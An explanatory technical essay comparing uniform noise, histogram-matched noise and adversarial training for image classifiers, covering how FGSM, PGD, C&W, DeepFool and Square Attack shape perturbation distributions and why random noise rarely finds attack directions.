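# Uniform and attack-derived perturbation distributions in training image classifiers

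## Perturbations, attacks and what it means to match a distribution

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network today, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Very small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding such changes an attack. One family of defences trains the classifier on images that already contain small changes, in the hope that it learns to label them correctly anyway. These changes can be random or computed by an attack. The two kinds differ statistically in several ways, only some of which may matter for robustness.

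### Images, perturbations and balls

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 coloured dots, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes d = 3,072 numbers. The image is a point x in d-dimensional space. A perturbation δ is another list of d numbers, added to x entry by entry. Here, "pixel" means one of the d numbers, so a coloured dot counts as three pixels.

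Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure its size. The max-norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any pixel. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The epsilon ball is the set of perturbations whose norm is at most ε. Under the max-norm it is a hypercube, because each pixel can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. Under the Euclidean norm it is round, and a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) gives ε = 8/255 as its example for the max-norm, a change of eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

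Two perturbations in the same hypercube can have different lengths. A corner of the cube, where every pixel value has moved by exactly ε, is ε√d from the centre, or about 55ε for CIFAR-10. Uniform noise, whose pixel values are drawn independently and uniformly from [−ε, ε], has a typical length of ε√(d/3), or 32ε for CIFAR-10. Comparing kinds of noise at the same ε therefore does not control for length.

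### How an attack computes a perturbation

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y, so a confident mistake has a high loss. An attack holds θ fixed and searches for a small change δ to the input that increases the loss (lecture notes from MIT). The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, a list of d numbers giving the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases.

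The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign comes from the shape of the ball. If g is the gradient, a small perturbation changes the loss by roughly the sum of δⱼgⱼ over all pixels j. Inside a hypercube, each term can be maximized separately by setting δⱼ to ε with the sign of gⱼ. The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the |gⱼ|, and even a pixel with a tiny gradient moves the full distance. In the Euclidean ball, the best move is ε · g/‖g‖₂, so a pixel with a tiny gradient hardly moves. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) gives this formula alongside the max-norm one. The values that an attack gives to single pixels therefore depend partly on which ball the attacker has to stay in.

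For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one such classifier, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images when they were clean and 99% after FGSM perturbed them with ε = 0.25.

In a neural network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it begins at a point δ⁰ drawn uniformly from the ball and repeats

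δᵗ⁺¹ = Π( δᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is projection, the return to the nearest point of the ball. For the hypercube, projection just clips every pixel's change to [−ε, ε]. Implementations also clip x + δ so that it remains a valid image.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD for 20 steps with α = ε/4. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign then needs at most eight steps to cross the whole range from −ε to +ε, after which clipping keeps it at the limit, while a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign can finish anywhere in between. FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly +ε or −ε, before any clipping to valid brightness. PGD need not, so how far its values concentrate at the two ends has to be measured.

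Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack and ε. It depends on the attack as well as the classifier, since an attack that is weak or hindered by uninformative gradients (gradient masking) gives too high a figure.

### Training on the worst case and training on the average

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

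minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images and labels and S is the epsilon ball. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately; the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that come out. Since θ changes with every update, the perturbations go out of date, and the procedure computes new ones against the current model. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same scheme with FGSM, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones.

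Training on noise replaces the maximum by a second average:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ E over δ drawn from q of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here q is a distribution fixed before training, such as uniform noise on the hypercube. Most implementations draw new noise each time they train on an image. Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, instead drew a handful of perturbations per image at the start and reused them throughout training. Either way, q contains no information about the classifier.

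For any distribution inside the ball, the expected loss is at most the worst-case loss, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) use this inequality to build their method in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training minimises an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform noise. Even a very low average loss over the ball does not guarantee a low worst-case loss, because the classifier can still fail at a few points, and an attack searches for those points. The average can still be a useful target. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) aim for probabilistic robustness rather than robust accuracy. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier stays correct under a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution.

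Histogram-matched noise is one of two intermediate choices between the plain uniform draw and the full attack. Each pixel of the training noise is drawn independently from the perturbation histogram, which pools all the single-pixel changes an attack makes across many images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar method. A small network also generates noise independently at each pixel position, but its distribution is tuned to raise the classifier's loss rather than copied from an attack's histogram.

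The other choice is to keep whole perturbations, or a model of them, so that the pixels still vary together as they did in the attack. *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) describes a direct version that adds FGSM and PGD examples to the training data without changing the training process. A universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many images, also stores structure that spans the whole image.

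### Three levels of matching

"Noise with the attack's distribution" can mean at least three things, because an attack has more than one distribution.

The coarsest level is the perturbation histogram, a distribution over single numbers. It gives the share of pixel changes near +ε, near zero and so on, but not which pixel or image they came from. It still determines the typical length of the noise, since the expected squared length is d times the mean squared pixel change.

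The joint distribution is over whole perturbations, each a list of d numbers, so it includes every regularity in how pixels vary together, such as neighbouring pixels sharing a sign. It determines the histogram, but many different joint distributions can share the same histogram. For example, a histogram with half its mass at +ε and half at −ε could come from an attack that only ever uses two patterns, or from random-sign noise, which is spread evenly over all 2³⁰⁷² corners of the CIFAR-10 hypercube.

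The finest level is the conditional distribution, that of the perturbation given this image, this label and these parameters. Averaging it over the images gives back the joint distribution. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, show that this is the level at which adversarial training operates. They rewrite the min-max objective as an average over perturbations drawn from a distribution λ(δ | x, y), with λ chosen to make the expected loss as high as possible. Under a mild condition on the loss they derive a formula for the best choice:

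λ*(δ | x, y) = max(0, L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ) / γ

The constants μ and γ depend on the image and label and make the probabilities add up to one. A perturbation whose loss is below the threshold μ is never selected, and above μ its density grows in proportion to the excess. As γ shrinks, the distribution concentrates on the single worst perturbation. Because the loss depends on θ, λ* changes whenever the classifier does. Robey and colleagues add that a fixed λ reduces the scheme to ordinary random data augmentation, and that the optimal λ is neither Gaussian nor isotropic (the same in all directions).

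PGD does not sample exactly from λ*, but its random start makes its output random, and Zhang and colleagues describe PGD with restarts as drawing from an implicit distribution given the image and label. That distribution can be wide. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles close to 90°, though their losses were nearly equal. Conditioning on the image and the model therefore does not single out one perturbation.

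The four ways of choosing a training perturbation match an attack as follows.

| Training perturbation | Single-pixel histogram | Joint distribution | Given the image and current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | no | no | no |
| Histogram-matched noise | yes | no | no |
| Samples that keep the attack's structure | roughly | roughly | at most the image, not the current model |
| Fresh attack at each update | yes | yes | yes |

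### A two-pixel example

For example, a classifier might add the two pixels of an image, x₁ and x₂, and label the image A if the sum is below some threshold and B if it is above. An attack must raise the sum for an image of class A and lower it for one of class B, so it uses the perturbations (+ε, +ε) and (−ε, −ε) respectively. With equally many images of each class, each pixel's perturbation histogram is half +ε and half −ε.

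If we draw each pixel's perturbation independently from that histogram, all four corners of the square come up equally often. Two of them, (+ε, −ε) and (−ε, +ε), leave the sum unchanged, and the attack never uses them. The attack does use the other two, but the draw ignores the label, so each is applied to the wrong class half the time. An image of class A therefore receives its own attack in a quarter of draws. In another quarter it receives (−ε, −ε), which pushes it further into class A and makes it easier to classify.

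Sampling from the joint distribution removes the two useless corners, so every draw is a pattern that the attack uses, but half the time it is applied to the wrong class. Only sampling from the conditional distribution gives each image its own attack every time.

Histogram-matched noise tests the classifier harder on average than uniform noise does, because the sum shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.4ε instead of about 0.8ε. The attack shifts the sum by 2ε, always in the harmful direction.

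Suppose next that training changes the classifier to compare x₁ − x₂ with a threshold instead. The attack on class A becomes (+ε, −ε) and the attack on class B becomes (−ε, +ε). Every perturbation in the old collection is now useless, since it leaves the difference unchanged. The histogram is still half and half, so it can't be used to detect the change in the attacks.

If there are d pixels instead of two, and the attack uses one corner per image, an independent draw from the same histogram has probability 2⁻ᵈ of landing on that corner.

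### The argument

The case for histogram-matched noise has an intuitive pull, and it helps to have its steps apart.

1. The changes that gradient-based attacks such as PGD make to single pixels are not uniformly distributed over [−ε, ε].
2. The more closely the perturbations in training resemble those of an attack, the more robust the classifier becomes to that attack.
3. Independent noise drawn from the attack's perturbation histogram resembles the attack's perturbations more closely than uniform noise does, in a respect that matters for robustness.
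4. Therefore, at the same ε, training on histogram-matched noise gives higher robust accuracy than training on uniform noise.

Premise 1 is only about the histogram, and we can settle it by measurement. Premise 2 is about resemblance at an unspecified level, which premise 3 defines. The conclusion compares two kinds of noise and does not include the much stronger claim that either would equal adversarial training.

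A direct test would train one classifier on each kind of noise, with everything else equal, then test both against the strongest available attacks. No published study appears to have done this with a measured PGD histogram, so evidence on the conclusion must come from similar experiments.

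## What the histograms of different attacks look like

For most attacks, the update rule roughly predicts the histogram. It also explains why the histogram changes so much with an attack's settings.

### Uniform noise and FGSM

The histogram of uniform noise is flat, and 10% of the pixel changes lie within 0.1ε of one end or the other.

The histogram of max-norm FGSM has two spikes, at −ε and +ε, whose relative heights depend on how often the gradient is positive. When the spikes are equally high, the histogram is the same as that of random-sign noise.

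FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged when its gradient is exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero. This happens when the pixel feeds only into inactive units of the network, or when the classifier is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. In the second case, the whole image can stay unchanged.

The other exception comes from the valid brightness range. A pixel at brightness 0 can't get darker, and one at 0.01 can fall by only 0.01. On handwritten digits, where most of the image is black background, this can add a large third spike at zero. Uniform noise loses its flatness in the same way, because clipping turns every negative draw at a black pixel into zero.

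### PGD on a single pixel

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) describes FGSM as PGD with one step of size ε. With more steps, a pixel's final value depends on a sequence of gradient signs. A toy model can illustrate this dependence, though it provides no measurements.

In a simple model, one pixel's perturbation δ starts at 0. At each step it moves by ε/4, up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p, independently of earlier steps, and is clipped to [−ε, ε]. The perturbation can then take only nine values, the multiples of ε/4 from −ε to ε.

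Over many steps, the probability of each level settles down. Once it has, the flow from any level k up to level k + 1 must equal the flow back down, since otherwise one side would keep filling up. If πₖ is the probability of level k, then

πₖ · p = πₖ₊₁ · (1 − p)

so neighbouring levels differ by the factor r = p/(1 − p). Making the nine probabilities add up to one gives, for r ≠ 1,

π(+ε) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r⁹)

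The mass at +ε is about 0.89 for p = 0.9 and about 0.57 for p = 0.7. For p = 0.5, where the gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative, all nine levels have equal mass, about 0.11 each. In a real image, the gradient is mostly positive at some pixels and mostly negative at others. If half the pixels have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the pooled histogram has a spike of about 0.44 at each end and a little mass in between.

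PGD produces spikes in the histogram when the gradient signs are consistent from step to step. With random signs, an attack produces a nearly flat histogram, like that of uniform noise.

An attack can also end before the distribution reaches its long-run shape. With p = 0.5 and a start at zero, 20 steps leave about 18% of pixels at the centre level but only 5% at each neighbouring level, because a pixel that has not yet hit a bound is always an even number of levels from its start after an even number of steps. With p = 0.9, this even-odd pattern hardly matters, because a pixel reaches the bound after about five steps on average.

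PGD usually starts from uniform random noise, as in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020). This shifts each pixel's nine possible levels by a random offset. The offset disappears the first time the pixel reaches a bound, but pixels that never reach one keep theirs, so some of the initial noise remains in the interior of the histogram.

We can judge how consistent the signs are in practice from the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which Durgule measured during PGD on small networks trained to recognise greyscale pictures of clothing. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. At the first step, the mean cosine was 0.758 for a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained at ε = 0.2.

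These cosines can be roughly converted to sign probabilities. If gradient entries were Gaussian and their signs independent over time, the cosines would correspond to p of about 0.87 and 0.68, and the toy model would put about 85% and 53% of the pixels at a bound. The 53% is probably too low, since the gradients of the ε = 0.2 network became more aligned at later steps. Still, the same attack can plausibly have quite different histograms on two networks that differ only in how they were trained.

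The toy model also ignores that the gradient depends on the pixel's value. If the loss peaks at some interior value, the gradient is positive below the peak and negative above it, so PGD with a fixed step moves back and forth across the peak. The pixel then stays in the interior however long the attack runs.

### What measurements show

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that running PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 produced perturbations that lay mostly on vertices of the max-norm ball, with similar results on ImageNet. The paper's explanation is that each PGD step solves a linear problem over the ball, and a linear function reaches its maximum there at a vertex.

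*GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that across 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, 70.43% of the pixel changes under the max-norm were exactly +ε or −ε. Uniform noise would have essentially none at those two values, so premise 1 holds for this attack.

However, the remaining 30% of values, a substantial share, lie between the bounds, so the perturbation is not strictly at a corner of the cube, where every value would be ±ε. Some of these values probably fell short of the bound only because the pixel reached black or white. In the toy model, 70% at the bounds corresponds to p ≈ 0.77, but this match means little because AutoAttack combines attacks with different rules.

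Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) make a stronger observation in *Square Attack* that successful max-norm perturbations usually have the value ±ε in every component, except where the pixel is clipped to the valid range, at max(0, x − ε) or min(1, x + ε). They use this to motivate their attack and don't give a percentage, so the 70% figure is the better guide to what share of components to expect strictly between −ε and ε.

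Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, measured the mean and skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of the pixel changes in patches of PGD noise. They attacked each of 1,000 ImageNet images at five values of ε, from 1/255 to 16/255, using ten steps of 1.6/255, and cut 100 random square patches from each of the 5,000 perturbations. The mean and skewness were both close to zero.

The mean and skewness show that PGD noise is roughly symmetric, but not what shape it has. Uniform noise, two equal spikes and a bell curve all have zero mean and zero skewness. The mean is small partly because no patch mean can exceed ε, which is at most 0.063 here. Skewness doesn't depend on scale, so it is more informative than the mean.

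### Step size, number of steps and stopping rule

The interior of a PGD histogram depends partly on the attacker's settings. A pixel can move at most the number of steps times the step size, and it may have to move up to 2ε to get from one bound to the other.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) take K steps of size 2.5ε/K, which they call conventional. The size is chosen to overshoot slightly so that the projection takes effect. They use ten steps, so each is ε/4, as in the toy model, and a pixel that starts at the wrong bound can reverse direction only about once and still reach the opposite bound.

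With smaller steps, much of the budget can go unused. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that under some standard step sizes the perturbation never reached size ε, which made the effective budget significantly lower than the nominal one. They chose a larger step by treating the attack as a random walk with T steps over d pixels:

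step = ε / (√T · z)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/d, about 4.36 for ImageNet. They then doubled the result for good measure. They say themselves that the random-walk assumption is almost certainly false and that they use it only as a rule of thumb.

The rule ensures that the largest pixel change reaches ε, because the max-norm depends only on the largest change. Under the same random-walk assumption, and ignoring clipping, a typical pixel changes by only 0.23ε (ε/4.36), and doubling the step raises this to just 0.46ε. An attack can therefore use its whole max-norm budget while most of its histogram is well inside the bounds.

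The paper's printed formula for the max-norm projection rescales the entire perturbation when its largest entry exceeds the bound, whereas standard PGD clips each pixel separately. Rescaling leaves only the pixels with the largest change at the bound, so it removes most of the spikes that clipping creates.

*Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) sets the step to ε/T for T steps, so the sum of the steps cannot leave the ball. Starting from zero, a pixel's perturbation reaches the bound only if its gradient sign never changes. In the one-pixel model with T = 10, the mass at +ε drops from 0.89 to 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for p = 0.9, and from 0.57 to 0.03 for p = 0.7. The perturbation follows a binomial distribution, which for p = 0.7 peaks around 0.4ε rather than at +ε.

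The histogram also depends on which perturbation the attack returns. The version of PGD in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) returns the perturbation with the highest loss, not the last one. If the loss peaked early, the returned perturbation has had fewer steps to reach the bounds.

The experiment by Cha and colleagues mixes several of these cases, because the step stayed at 1.6/255 while ε varied. At ε = 1/255, one step covers most of the distance between the bounds. At ε = 16/255, a pixel starting from the centre reaches a bound only if all ten signs agree. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) had already concluded that one can't assume the perturbation follows a particular distribution. This holds for PGD because changing its settings alone can change the distribution.

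### Euclidean and minimum-size attacks

The best Euclidean step is proportional to the gradient, so the histogram of a one-step attack is the histogram of the gradient entries, rescaled. It has no spikes at a bound because pixels have no individual bounds beyond the trivial limit of ε. When a perturbation grows too long, projection shrinks all its entries by the same factor.

On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, but the budget would also allow one pixel to change by half the full range. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that Euclidean perturbations tend to be more localised than max-norm ones, with large changes to some pixels and minimal changes to many others. A histogram of these changes has a tall peak near zero and long tails. Their own Euclidean attack imitates this pattern by adding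 patches with two centres of opposite sign. The change fades with distance from each centre but never quite reaches zero.

Minimum-size attacks have no fixed ε at all. They look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool, one of the best known, treats the classifier as linear around the current image and steps to the nearest boundary between classes. As *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) describes it, the attack repeats this and adds up the steps. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, one step is enough to reach the boundary:

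δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The weights w determine the shape of an image's histogram, and the image's distance from the boundary determines its width. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) measured DeepFool perturbations on the ImageNet networks AlexNet and VGG-19. Their length relative to the image averaged about 10⁻³, but the smallest were around 10⁻⁸ for AlexNet and 10⁻⁷ for VGG-19. Pooling perturbations of such different sizes gives a histogram with a very sharp peak at zero, and its tails come from the images that were hardest to attack.

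The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to change the label. *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression* (2021) explains that the attack keeps the image valid through a change of variable. This avoids the pile-up of pixel values at black and white that clipping produces.

Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, compared Euclidean C&W with PGD at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. The largest change in an image averaged 2.22 for C&W on VGG19 and 1.68 on ResNet50, against 8.00 for PGD on both. She noticed no pattern in C&W's pixel changes that would help detect the attack. C&W also has a parameter that sets how confident the misclassification must be, and raising it widens the histogram. On a third network, whose inputs run from −1 to 1, raising this parameter from 0 to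 100 increased the average largest change from 0.02 to 0.27.

The classifier under attack affects the width at least as much. *PDPGD* (2021) gives average Euclidean perturbation sizes for several attacks on MNIST, the standard set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits. On an ordinary network, the averages were 1.13 for DeepFool, 1.01 for C&W and 0.98 for the paper's own attack. On a network adversarially trained under the max-norm, they were 5.03, 2.08 and 1.06. A histogram of DeepFool's perturbations on the second network would mostly reflect how inefficient DeepFool is there, since the paper's own attack succeeded with perturbations barely larger than before.

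### Sparse attacks and Square Attack

Some attacks limit how many pixels they change instead of how much they change each one. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, gives the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the one-pixel attack as examples. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, which accounts for three of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its histogram therefore has a spike at exactly zero containing at least 99.9% of the values, and the rest can fall anywhere the brightness range allows.

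*PDPGD* reports that sparse attacks on an ordinary network changed, on average, between about 7 and 14 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, or less than 2%. The averages varied much more on the network adversarially trained under the max-norm, where SparseFool, a sparse relative of DeepFool, changed 249 pixels and the paper's own attack changed fewer than four.

The few pixels that a sparse attack changes can change a lot. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), an attack that penalises the sum of the absolute changes produced digits whose largest change averaged 0.876, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. PGD adds noise to all the pixels as ε grows. Independent noise drawn from a sparse attack's histogram would look like scattered specks, and uniform noise of any width would be a poor substitute.

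Square Attack is at the opposite extreme. It uses no gradients, but proposes random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. The max-norm version begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each +ε or −ε in every colour channel. It then picks a random square, adds +2ε or −2ε to all of it in each channel, and clips to the ball. This sets the perturbation of every pixel in the square to +ε or −ε, whatever it was before, except where that would take the pixel outside its valid range. The two spikes in Square Attack's histogram therefore result from its design and aren't further evidence that successful perturbations lie at corners.

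They show that an attack can succeed without interior values. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) also supports this. Its attack, SignHunter, searches for the signs of the gradient and ignores the magnitudes, and it achieved the highest evasion rate on two public attack challenges. The interior mass in a PGD histogram may therefore contribute little to the attack's strength. If so, reproducing it in training noise would help little.

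### Length

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the typical Euclidean length is about 1.00 for uniform noise and 1.74 for a corner of the cube. PGD perturbations fall in between. The toy-model rows below use the long-run distribution and are illustrations only.

| Perturbation | Share of pixels at ±ε | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0% | 1.00 |
| Toy PGD, p = 0.5 | 22% | 1.12 |
| Toy PGD, p = 0.7 | 57% | 1.50 |
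| Toy PGD, p = 0.9 | 89% | 1.69 |
| Corner: FGSM, random-sign noise, Square Attack (before clipping to valid brightness) | 100% | 1.74 |

The AutoAttack measurement gives a lower bound on the root-mean-square change without relying on the toy model. If 70.43% of the values are at ±ε, the root-mean-square change is at least 0.84ε, even if all the others are zero. For uniform noise, it is 0.58ε, so noise matched to the AutoAttack histogram would be at least 45% larger by this measure at the same ε.

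If histogram-matched noise trained a more robust classifier, the reason might be the noise's length rather than the shape of its distribution. A useful control would be uniform noise on a range √3 times as wide, from about −1.73ε to 1.73ε, which is as long as a corner perturbation. This noise can leave the epsilon ball, but training noise doesn't have to stay inside it.

### What pooling hides

Pooling the changes into a histogram discards their positions, so FGSM, Square Attack and random-sign noise can have the same histogram even though their directions differ. A perturbation's effect depends more on its direction than on its values.

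Pooling also hides differences between images. Suppose an attack moves every pixel by ±ε in half of the images and changes nothing in the other half because it finds no gradient. The pooled histogram has half its mass at zero and a quarter at each of −ε and +ε. Independent draws from it would move about half the pixels in every image, which the attack never does. DeepFool has the same problem. In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, images of the same class needed perturbations of similar size, and some classes needed smaller ones than others. Histogram-matched noise would give every image a perturbation of about the same size.

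Symmetry can also be an artefact of pooling. An attack that brightened half the images uniformly and darkened the rest would have a perfectly symmetric histogram. The patches that Cha and colleagues examined are more informative, provided that the individual patch means were small and did not merely cancel in the average. Another of their results suggests that the individual means were small. Repeated local averaging of attacked images, which works only if neighbouring changes largely cancel, restored an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 44.92% under a PGD attack at ε = 16/255 that did not take the averaging into account.

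In the attack, clipping to the valid range produces zeros at black and white pixels. Histogram-matched noise scatters those zeros over all pixels, including mid-grey ones that the attack would have moved by ε. Training then clips the noise again when adding it to an image, so the noise ends up with more zeros than the histogram it came from.

A histogram can look right even when the attack is broken. Lindqvist found that on VGG19 and ResNet50, FGSM and PGD lowered positive pixel values by ε and raised negative ones by ε, moving all values towards the interval from 0 to 1. There is no reason to expect the gradient's signs to follow this pattern. These networks subtract an average colour from their inputs, which then range from about −124 to 151. The attacks probably clipped these inputs to between 0 and 1 by mistake, which would explain the changes. The histogram of those perturbations would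 still have shown two clean spikes at ±ε, even though pixel brightness, not the gradient, determined their signs.

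## Why random perturbations miss the directions that attacks find

Drawing noise from an attack's histogram makes the noise longer but leaves its direction random. When the loss is close to linear around an image, we can calculate how much length and direction each affect the loss, then check how closely real networks match the calculation.

### Length and direction in a linear model

If the gradient g is constant near an image, the change in loss, which is the sum of all the δⱼgⱼ, equals

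‖δ‖₂ · ‖g‖₂ · (cosine of the angle between δ and g)

The histogram sets the typical length ‖δ‖₂ but not the cosine, which depends on which pixels go up and which go down.

FGSM makes every term positive and so raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the |gⱼ|. With random-sign noise, the term for pixel j is +ε|gⱼ| or −ε|gⱼ| with equal probability, so the average change is zero. Each term has variance ε²gⱼ², and the variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of the change is ε‖g‖₂. A uniform draw from [−ε, ε] has variance ε²/3, so the standard deviation of the change is ε‖g‖₂/√3.

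Moving from uniform to random-sign noise multiplies the typical change in loss by √3, or about 1.73. No other zero-centred distribution of values within [−ε, ε] can gain more, because random-sign noise already gives every entry the largest allowed magnitude, ε. Choosing the signs from the loss gradient g, with the magnitudes unchanged, gains a further factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. This factor is large only when the gradient is spread over many entries. For CIFAR-10 it is √d, or about 55, if all d gradient entries have the same magnitude, and about 44 if they are normally distributed around zero. It falls to 1 if a single entry carries the whole gradient, in which case random noise gets the direction right half the time.

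The histogram's mean and variance affect how independent noise changes the loss, but its finer shape hardly matters. If the loss is locally linear, the change is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so it nearly follows a normal distribution whatever the histogram's shape. Two spikes, a flat range and a bell curve with equal means and variances would all change the loss in about the same way.

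### A margin at a tenth of the attack's budget

For example, suppose d = 3,072, every gradient entry has magnitude a, and the label changes once the loss has risen by 0.1 · ε · d · a, a tenth of the increase FGSM could achieve. An attack can then change the label by shifting each pixel value by only 0.1ε.

Random-sign noise at the full ε changes the loss with a standard deviation of ε · √d · a. The margin is therefore 0.1 · √3072 ≈ 5.5 standard deviations away, and the noise has about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of crossing it. For uniform noise, the margin is 9.6 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 4 in 10²².

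Counting pixels leads to the same conclusion. Random signs match the sign of the gradient at 1,536 of the 3,072 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 28. Crossing the margin requires a match at about 1,690 pixels, or 55%. An attack that knows the gradient can easily match that many, but random signs almost never do, because 1,690 is about 5.5 standard deviations above the average.

Noise matched to the AutoAttack histogram falls between these cases. Its root-mean-square change is at least 0.84ε, so the margin is between 5.5 and 6.6 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is between about 2 in 100 billion and 1.5 in 100 million. Matching the histogram can therefore multiply the chance of an error by more than a trillion, but that chance remains negligible. Training for 200 passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes ten million noise draws. If every image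 had this margin, random-sign noise would cross it an average of 0.15 times in the whole run.

Random-sign noise would have to change each pixel by about 2.4ε to cross the margin in 1% of draws, 24 times as much as the smallest successful attack.

### Probing trained networks with noise

A similar calculation works for noise in a Euclidean ball. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an image at distance r from a flat decision boundary, so that the shortest successful attack has length r. They draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R ≥ r and prove that

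P(the label changes) ≤ ½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

At d = 3,072, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁹² for noise up to twice the attack's length, 3 × 10⁻²⁸ for up to five times and 10⁻⁷ for up to ten times. Sutton and colleagues add that in high dimensions it makes little difference whether the noise is drawn from a ball, a cube or a bell curve, because almost all draws have nearly the same length.

When noise has a fixed max-norm ε, its Euclidean length grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. But random-sign noise typically moves an image only a distance of ε along the straight line to the decision boundary, whatever the dimension, while FGSM can move it by up to ε√d. Raising the dimension at a fixed ε therefore strengthens the attack but not the noise.

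To see whether trained networks behave like this, Sutton and colleagues split several image collections into two-class problems and trained a small convolutional network on each. They attacked every image with a gradient-based method and recorded the length of the successful perturbation. For each image where the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls of one, two, five and ten times that length. An image counted as flipped if even one of the 2,000 draws changed its label. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks and all 1,000 classes, and sampled only at ten times the length. The figures below are for test or validation images, and the two-class figures are medians over pairs of classes.

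| Images | Numbers per image | Attack succeeds | Flipped at 2× | Flipped at 5× | Flipped at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

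On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on about 90% of the images, but trying 2,000 random perturbations per image, at up to twice the attack's length, found an error for only 0.17% of these successfully attacked images. The share of individual random perturbations that caused an error must be far smaller. At ten times the attack's length, the drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet is as the theorem would lead us to expect from a higher dimension, although the networks and the number of classes also differ.

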